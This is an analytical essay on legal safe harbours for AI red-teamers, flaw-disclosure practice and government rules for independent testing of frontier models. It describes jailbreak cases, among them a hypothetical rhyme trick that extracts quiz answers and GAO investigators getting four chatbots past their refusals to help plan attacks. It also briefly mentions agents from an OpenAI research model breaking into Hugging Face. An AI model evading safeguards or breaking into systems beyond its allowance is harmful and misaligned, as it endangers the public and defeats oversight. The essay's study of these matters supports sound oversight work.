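Lawsuits against AI safety researchers are so far mostly a fear. Longpre and colleagues describe no case of an AI developer suing a good-faith safety researcher, and none seems to have become public since. The nearest example is from February 2024, when OpenAI responded to a copyright suit by the New York Times by telling the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain evidence. But the Times was already suing OpenAI, so its position was very different from that of a researcher reporting a flaw.

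The fear has some basis in other fields. In 2001 a Princeton team withdrew a talk on weaknesses in a system for protecting digital music after an industry group threatened legal action. In 2023 academics dropped or changed studies of the social network X because they feared it would sue.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is one of two US laws that cause most of the concern. It lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The ruling makes it harder to treat a breach of a chatbot's terms as hacking, but the court left open whether a contract can set the limits of someone's access. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban probably has a weaker defence.

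The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. It isn't clear whether talking a chatbot out of a refusal counts as a bypass. Researchers asked for an exemption, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. The Office thought the researchers' main obstacles, such as account bans, did not come from section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them. An exemption for ordinary security research remains, and the next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

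Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. The policy covers the testing of a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include a biased answer or bad medical advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, has urged the department to protect good-faith AI research too, according to Cohen and Sherrets of HackerOne in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

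As of late 2026, US law appears to offer no general protection for this research. A researcher who tests a public chatbot through their own account and harms nobody probably runs little risk of a lawsuit, but can't be sure. The legal risk is greater with image generators, because asking for certain images can be a crime in some places, regardless of the reason.

### How software companies handle uninvited hackers

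Software companies face the same problem, and many deal with it through a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy lists the systems outsiders may test, what they must not do, and where to send reports. A hacker who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the company time to repair it, usually 90 days, before publishing the details. The deadline gives the company a chance to protect its customers but keeps it from postponing the repair indefinitely.

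Some companies pay a bounty for useful reports. Many also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing that keeps to the rules. HackerOne considers a safe harbour a baseline requirement for working with hackers. If a company and a hacker disagree about whether the work was in good faith, HackerOne tells them to look to common practice in security research.

OpenAI follows similar customs when it finds flaws in other companies' software, and it reserves the right to disclose a flaw if the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence. That is more freedom than it gave the invited testers whose contracts required OpenAI's written approval to publish.

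### Where AI flaws don't fit

Many AI flaws can't be repaired the way software bugs often can, by correcting a faulty line of code and showing that the attack no longer works. In 2024 OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". More training may make a bad answer rarer without getting rid of it, and a new filter may also block harmless questions. So the developer may still have no real fix when the 90 days are up.

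One flaw can also affect many companies. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a weakness in one system is often present in similar ones. If a researcher tells only one developer, waits for the repair and then publishes, criminals can try the method on the other systems. The makers of apps built on the model also need to know, but outsiders often can't tell which model an app uses. People who have downloaded a model may never replace it with a corrected version.

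Companies and researchers may disagree about whether something is a flaw, such as a chatbot telling a crude joke. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, a developer that tries the researcher's prompt once may not see the problem.

### The safe harbour proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two promises. The legal one is not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat such research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the work. Researchers would have to test only the listed systems, report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, avoid damage, and stop if they came across private data.

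Under the other promise, which the paper calls a technical safe harbour, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict a study on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

Both promises do little to protect researchers if the company alone decides who is acting in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. Longpre and colleagues consider removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. They are probably right, because a company is most likely to doubt a researcher's good faith when the findings embarrass it.

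On account access, the paper offers two ways to tell researchers from criminals. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access and take responsibility for misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. Or the company could control access itself but run a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent review. Appeals are easier for a company to accept, but the researcher may be locked out until someone rules on the appeal.

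OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the paper, none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

### Following one flaw through the 2025 proposal

A safe harbour protects researchers but doesn't get their report to everyone who needs to fix the flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The larger group behind this paper included people from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and several universities.

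Suppose a maths teacher uses a tutoring chatbot designed to give hints but never quiz answers. She discovers that it gives the answers if a pupil asks in rhyme. To find out how often this happens, she writes a script that sends 200 rhyming requests and 200 plain ones. The rhyming requests work 60 times (30%) and the plain ones twice (1%).

Many companies' terms forbid automatic data collection, so she might lose her account for running the script. If the company had a broad disclosure programme with a safe harbour, she could run it as long as she followed the rules, for example by leaving her pupils' data out of the test.

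She then fills in a flaw report that identifies the product, gives the time of the tests, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the answers broke. Tags help the developer decide how urgent it is. She also reports how often the attack worked. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the true rate is probably between about 24% and 37%, so a developer that tries one rhyme and gets a refusal can't conclude that she was mistaken.

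The same rhymes work on two rival chatbots. Without a shared system, she would have to find the right address at each company, and she would not know which other tutoring apps used the same models. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send her report to the affected developers and app makers. For a sensitive flaw, the centre would also set a publication date and handle requests for more time.

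The repairs might go like this:

- One developer trains its model further, and the success rate falls to 3%. If each of 30 pupils tries once and the attempts are independent, there is still a 60% chance that somebody gets the answers (1 − 0.97³⁰).
- Another adds a filter that blocks every message in rhyme, including the poems that pupils are writing for their English class.
- The third asks for two more months.

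The centre could refuse or grant the extra time, and publication would let other people repeat the teacher's tests. But somebody would still have to decide how rare the failure must be before it counts as fixed. A failure rate of 3% may be good enough for quiz answers, but it would not be for instructions on making a weapon.

### What developers accept in late 2026

OpenAI now accepts more kinds of reports than it did in 2024. Its policy on numbering security flaws still excludes jailbreaks and false answers, but in March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks of abuse and harm that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the program covers agents hijacked by an attacker's text, among other problems. OpenAI's older bounty had rewarded reports of 409 security flaws since April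 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Anthropic welcomes good-faith reports of security flaws, but its bug bounty rules exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers, which researchers can report by email instead. The company keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, though it generally presumes so if the researcher followed the rules. A separate programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its classifiers, but Anthropic gives the test questions only to accepted participants.

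HackerOne has written a model safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. As of January 2026, its documentation describes the text as in line with both papers by Longpre and colleagues, among other recommendations. Such a promise can protect researchers only from the company that adopts it. HackerOne warns that a company can't authorise tests of somebody else's AI system, which is a problem because many products run on another developer's model.

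### The covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all gave information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

GAO outlined its method but did not disclose the prompts. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO chose the chatbots using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an economic-damage scenario. It tested each chatbot once. All four at first refused or otherwise resisted, but the investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques. They checked the results through research, site visits and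 interviews with experts. In its public report, GAO does not identify which chatbot gave which answers.

The tests are good evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards of all four products at that time. They can't show how often an attempt would succeed or which product was safest, and GAO agreed that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

GAO's tests also don't show how much the chatbots helped. GAO says the information wasn't new but that the chatbots put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. However, it had no comparison group working without AI, as Anthropic objected. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO thought measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. The estimate of weeks or months is therefore a judgement, not a test result. The investigators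 also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and some of the chatbots' answers contained mistakes.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four companies said their products had improved since. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 earlier responses, and the model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Nobody outside OpenAI checked this result. The test was also fairly easy for a new model, because the investigators had tailored the requests to an older one and a real attacker would change them after a refusal.

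Testing in secret let GAO see how the companies treated an apparently dangerous customer. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. An academic who did the same would probably break the companies' terms and have much less protection than an investigator working for Congress.

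### Could a safe harbour protect criminals?

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection would depend on what people did, so someone a company caught planning an attack could not gain it merely by claiming to be doing research. Anyone who stole data or never reported a flaw would have broken the rules and lost the protection. Under HackerOne's model, researchers should also not withhold findings until they are paid.

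This works well for lawsuits, where there is a record to examine. It works less well for deciding whether to suspend an account, because a company has to decide while the conversation is still going on. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, perhaps to repair them or to break in. If the model's answer is itself dangerous, finding out later that the user never filed a report does little good.

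Vetting researchers beforehand would reduce that danger, and OpenAI has tried a version of it for people who defend computer systems. But if the company does the vetting, it is again choosing who tests its models. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helps. Vetting by universities would remove some of that favouritism, though it might exclude people like Southen, who had no academic post.

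How much vetting a tester needs should probably depend on the harm a successful attack could do. The teacher with her rhymes needs none, because a malicious user would gain only some quiz answers. For research on biological weapons, it is reasonable to vet people first and to keep automatic suspensions, with a fast appeal process. Strict account rules also do less to stop criminals than they seem to, since a criminal can return under a false name, while a researcher who wants to publish usually has to use a real one.

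## What have governments asked for, and what does the law require?

Governments have mostly asked, rather than required, developers to let outsiders test their models. As of early December 2026, no US law seems to require developers to give outside testers access to a frontier model before release. The European Union requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, but lets developers' own staff do it. American states have mainly required developers to publish safety plans, and Illinois will also require auditors to check that developers follow them.

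Checking whether a company followed its safety plan is different from testing its model. Suppose a developer's plan says two biologists will spend a week testing each new model. A compliance auditor would look at the biologists' contracts and records, and could pass the company without sending the model a prompt. The auditor would catch a developer that skipped the test, but wouldn't find out if a week was too short. A red team might get a dangerous answer from the model in an afternoon without knowing whether the company had followed its plan. A reviewer can also assess whether the plan itself is good enough, as METR partly did with Anthropic's risk reports.

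### The promises and the order of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to red team their models internally and externally before release. According to Rozen and Godoy of Reuters, they agreed to let independent experts check their models for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. The companies also promised to publish reports on important new models. But they could choose the experts themselves, and the government had no way to punish a company that didn't invite any.

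President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a 1950 law on industrial production for defence to require companies to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. The reports went to officials, not the public, and the order did not require companies to hire outside testers.

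The order did cover models still in training, unlike most later American measures. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its proposed rules for regular reports.

### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, the Trump administration extended the programme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

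The government tests models from five companies, but the companies don't all provide the same things, so the testing could differ considerably between them. Rozen and Godoy report that Google DeepMind promised access to its proprietary models and data, while Microsoft said it would build shared datasets and working methods with CAISI but did not name any models. OpenAI was working with CAISI on GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for people who defend computer systems. xAI did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions.

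CAISI concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and help with chemical or biological weapons. It has less reason to look for the bias or poor medical advice that other red teams might find. The public has learned about its findings on OpenAI and Anthropic mostly from the companies' own accounts.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington. An early draft of the resulting order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report. The White House called off the first signing over concerns about innovation, and the final order reduced the period to 30 days.

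The order that President Trump signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a voluntary process with several steps.

1. Government agencies develop a classified set of tests for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
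3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, which would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports generally describe them as coming before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under that wording, the government's access could begin on 1 September. If the 30 days ran back from the public release, access could not begin until 2 October, when the banks would already have the model.

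Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer five days and still take part. Even the full thirty days include only about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs, according to the voluntary AEF-1 standard.

The order covers only cyber ability, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could provide detailed information about biological viruses would not qualify. It does not say what the government should do with its access, so officials might red team a model or just run the classified benchmark. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they do not have to publish any. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

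Another part of the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That part doesn't mention good-faith researchers, so they still have to rely on the Justice Department's own policy.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, adds only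 that the tests measure models' offensive cyber abilities.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether a company took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

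It makes sense to keep some of the test questions secret, because a published list of hacking exercises could help attackers, and developers could train their models on it. But neither risk explains why the public can't know how long a typical review lasts or whether a model counted as a covered frontier model. Without such details, the public learns little more from hearing that the government reviewed a model than from hearing that its developer red-teamed it.

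### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is another voluntary measure. President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The accord mainly concerns how a company supervises itself. An auditor could help by finding that nobody had the authority to stop a dangerous test, which was one of OpenAI's problems before the break-in at Hugging Face. But auditing a company's internal controls doesn't require anyone to attack a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

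### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess both those risks and its precautions against them. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law requires only disclosure, so a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Disclosure still has some value because customers and reporters can see which companies used none.

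SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally. Every three months, a large developer normally has to send the state a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, and the company writes them itself.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may become good at questioning what developers tell it, but that is different from running the tests itself.

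From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to get an outside audit every year to check that they follow the state's rules for frontier models. No state had required this before, Broadband Breakfast reports. In the earlier example, the auditor would check whether the two biologists had done their week's work. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the Illinois law and helped shape New York's legislation. Their involvement may have made the duties more practical, but it also gave them a say in the rules they would be audited against.

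Two other California bills concern the people who do the checking. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have auditors of AI systems enrol with the state and let people report auditors for misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers' precautions. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage.

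### Two outside checks in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for outside scrutiny is still a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). As introduced, it would create both a compliance audit and a broader assessment by a licensed organisation.

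The compliance audit would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each would hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. It is unclear whether the rule on financial interests would exclude a firm such as Accenture, which has a commercial partnership with Anthropic but may own no part of it.

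The auditor would be entitled to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems as far as the audit reasonably required. The developer could protect secrets by restricting note-taking and requiring the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The broader assessment would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and precautions were adequate, including for models used only inside the company.

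To be "adequate" in the unusual sense used here, precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A very useful model could therefore be acceptable at a level of risk that would rule out a less useful one. The verifier would have to judge the benefits as well as the dangers, and skill at breaking safeguards doesn't help much in estimating benefits such as the value of a new medicine.

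The bill doesn't explicitly require the verifier to red-team anything. An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, technologies and methods, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. An applicant that planned only to read documents would probably struggle to show that its methods were adequate, but that depends on rules nobody has written yet.

Verifiers would report at least every six months. The bill lays down what happens next.

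- The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same moment.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing how it will correct any problems.
- Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department its response, including that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

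This would give verifiers more protection than most testers' contracts do now. A developer could not keep a bad finding from the government by asking for changes to a draft. It could redact the public version for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the department would review it. The report would also have to mention any limits on access that the verifier considered important, which could include having four days to test instead of 20.

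The developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed organisations. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, a rule meant to discourage verifiers from being lenient with clients. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes, so they would probably worry most about losing their licences.

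The department could also order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident. If a verifier judged that new information undermined its earlier conclusion, it would have to report this within seven days. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's release, internal use or further development. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the secretary could renew only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and failing to cooperate with a verifier up to $1 million a day.

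### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft already included independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology. As of 9 September, its page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action.

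CBS News reported in mid-September that a senior OpenAI executive had endorsed mandatory third-party safety reviews (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Two days later, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine several AI bills into one in time for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

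In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. It cites a Politico report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Those audits could let outsiders see how a model is being developed well before it is finished. Under the outline Trahan released on 19 November, federal officials could also order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

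Trahan and Obernolte's original bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the bill was meant to cover. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised version would leave stronger state laws in force. As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text of the revised version.

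On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without a comprehensive federal law. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, and a member would have to introduce it again.

Even a quick vote would not bring in verifiers soon. If the July text became law on 1 January 2027, the department would have until about the end of June to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first available one. If that licensing happened on 1 July 2027, they might not have to hire one until July 2028.

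Representative Pramila Jayapal (D-Washington) has outlined a stricter plan, the National AI Charter Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and that high-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release. The plan comes closer to compulsory government testing than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

### The European Union's duty to test

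The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce this duty from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

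The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing, so a developer can meet the basic duty with its own red team. The developer must keep a description of its adversarial tests for regulators but doesn't have to publish the results. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. No US agency has a comparable legal right to demand a frontier model for testing.

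The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, covers outsiders in more detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can try to show its compliance another way.

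Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluator. The second exception reflects how few such evaluators exist, though a developer might also use it to avoid outside scrutiny. A developer that relies on it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

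Signatories to the code also agree to run lighter tests at points throughout a model's life, based for instance on the amount of training so far or a change in who can use the model. This resembles UK AISI's idea of testing when the risk changes, but the code lets the developer choose the points and use automated tests.

After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including one with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. This promise is close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed, though the company handles applications for access. A researcher who opens an ordinary account may not get the same protection.

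The code calls for fairly detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries. Regulators can therefore learn much more than customers about what went wrong in a test.

### The United Kingdom and Asia

UK AISI is one of the most experienced government testing bodies, but no law gives it access to models. It relies on developers' cooperation, so it had no right to insist on access when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 until after release. UK AISI publishes some of its findings and shares others privately with the developers.

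In July 2024, the British government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to do this. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to report the results to the government. It does not require them to bring in outside testers. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

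China requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical document describes what this can involve. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and must get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The assessment is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming, and the provider can run it itself or hire somebody else. Much of it concerns content the state forbids, including political content, so passing is little evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

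### The measures compared

| Measure | Who tests or checks | When | Does it bind? | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Developers and experts they choose | Before release | No | In companies' own reports |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Developers, which report their red-team results | During training and afterwards | Yes, while in force | No, they went to the government |
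| CAISI agreements | Government scientists | Before and after release | No law requires a developer to join | Sometimes |
| US order of June 2026 and its framework | Government agencies, for cyber ability only | During development, and up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | No | No duty to publish |
| White House Accord, 2026 | External auditors, who check the company | Not tied to one model's release | No | No enforceable duty to publish |
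| California SB 53 | Developers, which disclose any use of outsiders | At release, with regular summaries on internal use | Yes | Release reports are; internal-use summaries are not |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers, which report to the state | From January 2027 | Yes | Safety disclosures are |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors, who check compliance | Every year from 2028 | Yes | It requires audits of compliance, not model tests |
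| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Yearly audits; verifiers' reports at least every six months, covering internal use | Not unless Congress passes it | Redacted reports would be |
| EU AI Act | Developers; the Commission can test too | Before release and later in the model's life | Yes | Mostly not |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | At chosen points in development, before release and after it | Only on companies that sign, as a way to comply with the Act | Sometimes, in summary |
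| UK AISI testing | Government scientists | Before and after release | No | Sometimes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers | Throughout the system's life | Yes, with a grace period for fines | Reports go to the government |
| China's security assessment | Providers or firms they hire | Before the public service begins | Yes | Generally not |

### Would they have covered the Hugging Face model?

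OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it is a useful test case for whether these measures apply during development, before a final model exists.

The June order lets developers submit models that are still under development, and hacking was the ability that mattered here. But the process is voluntary, and its 30-day period is counted back from a planned release to partners, which this model never had. The EU's duties probably would not have applied either, because the Act generally excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

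SB 53 comes closer, since it covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, though it is unclear whether a safety test counts as internal use. OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. If the timing of the company's quarterly summaries was unrelated to these events, there was about a 46% chance that one was due in that period (6 of the quarter's 13 weeks). Even then, OpenAI would have written it before its leaders understood how serious the signs were.

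The FRONTIER Act would have given an outside verifier the right to examine the company's systems and talk to its staff. A six-monthly report would have had only about a 23% chance (6 ÷ 26) of falling due during those six weeks, but the verifier is meant to work continuously. It could have raised the alarm sooner if an employee had mentioned what the agents were doing, or if it had known which records to ask for.

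The bill would probably also have made OpenAI report the break-in. It treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, and the developer must report such an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. SB 53, by contrast, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the agents at Hugging Face hurt nobody.

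## Should independent testing be compulsory, and who should pay for it?

The case for compulsory independent testing is strong for the few largest developers and much weaker for everyone else, at least while qualified testers are scarce. A legal duty would not be enough, because developers who choose and pay their own testers can look for lenient ones.

Support for some form of compulsory testing grew quickly in 2026. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups asked the Senate in a letter for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently", and for the government to write the safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic also want some compulsory checks, while the White House prefers voluntary ones. The proposals differ most on who chooses the tester, who pays, and what happens after a bad result.

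### A compulsory government test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Set thresholds would determine when an updated version needed another evaluation.

The government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that no private tester can match. It also doesn't need the developer's business. Under this plan taxpayers would fund CAISI, and the developer would have no say in who did the test.

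The weak point is that CAISI could recommend repairs after a bad result but could not block the release. If it found a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon, the developer would have to publish the finding and its own response, but could still release the model. OpenAI would rely on publicity and the threat of lawsuits to discourage such a release.

A developer could also release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline because it lacked staff or computers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title, points out that the duty would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to enforce it. If CAISI could test three models at once and five arrived in the same month, two might be released untested. A future Congress could end the duty in practice just by cutting CAISI's budget.

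American drug regulation avoids this problem. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their trials (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The regulator aims to finish by a target date, but if it misses the date, the drug doesn't automatically go on sale.

OpenAI would also have large developers hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with the rules, and have organisations certified by CAISI periodically examine matters such as internal deployment. These examinations could cover an unreleased model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

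In return, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that this could happen long before CAISI has reliable tests or certified assessors, leaving a period without working state laws or a working federal system.

Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed testing, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. But Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic offered to Congress would allow government action only over an imminent catastrophe, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The government could not act against a model just because it was very helpful to fraudsters.

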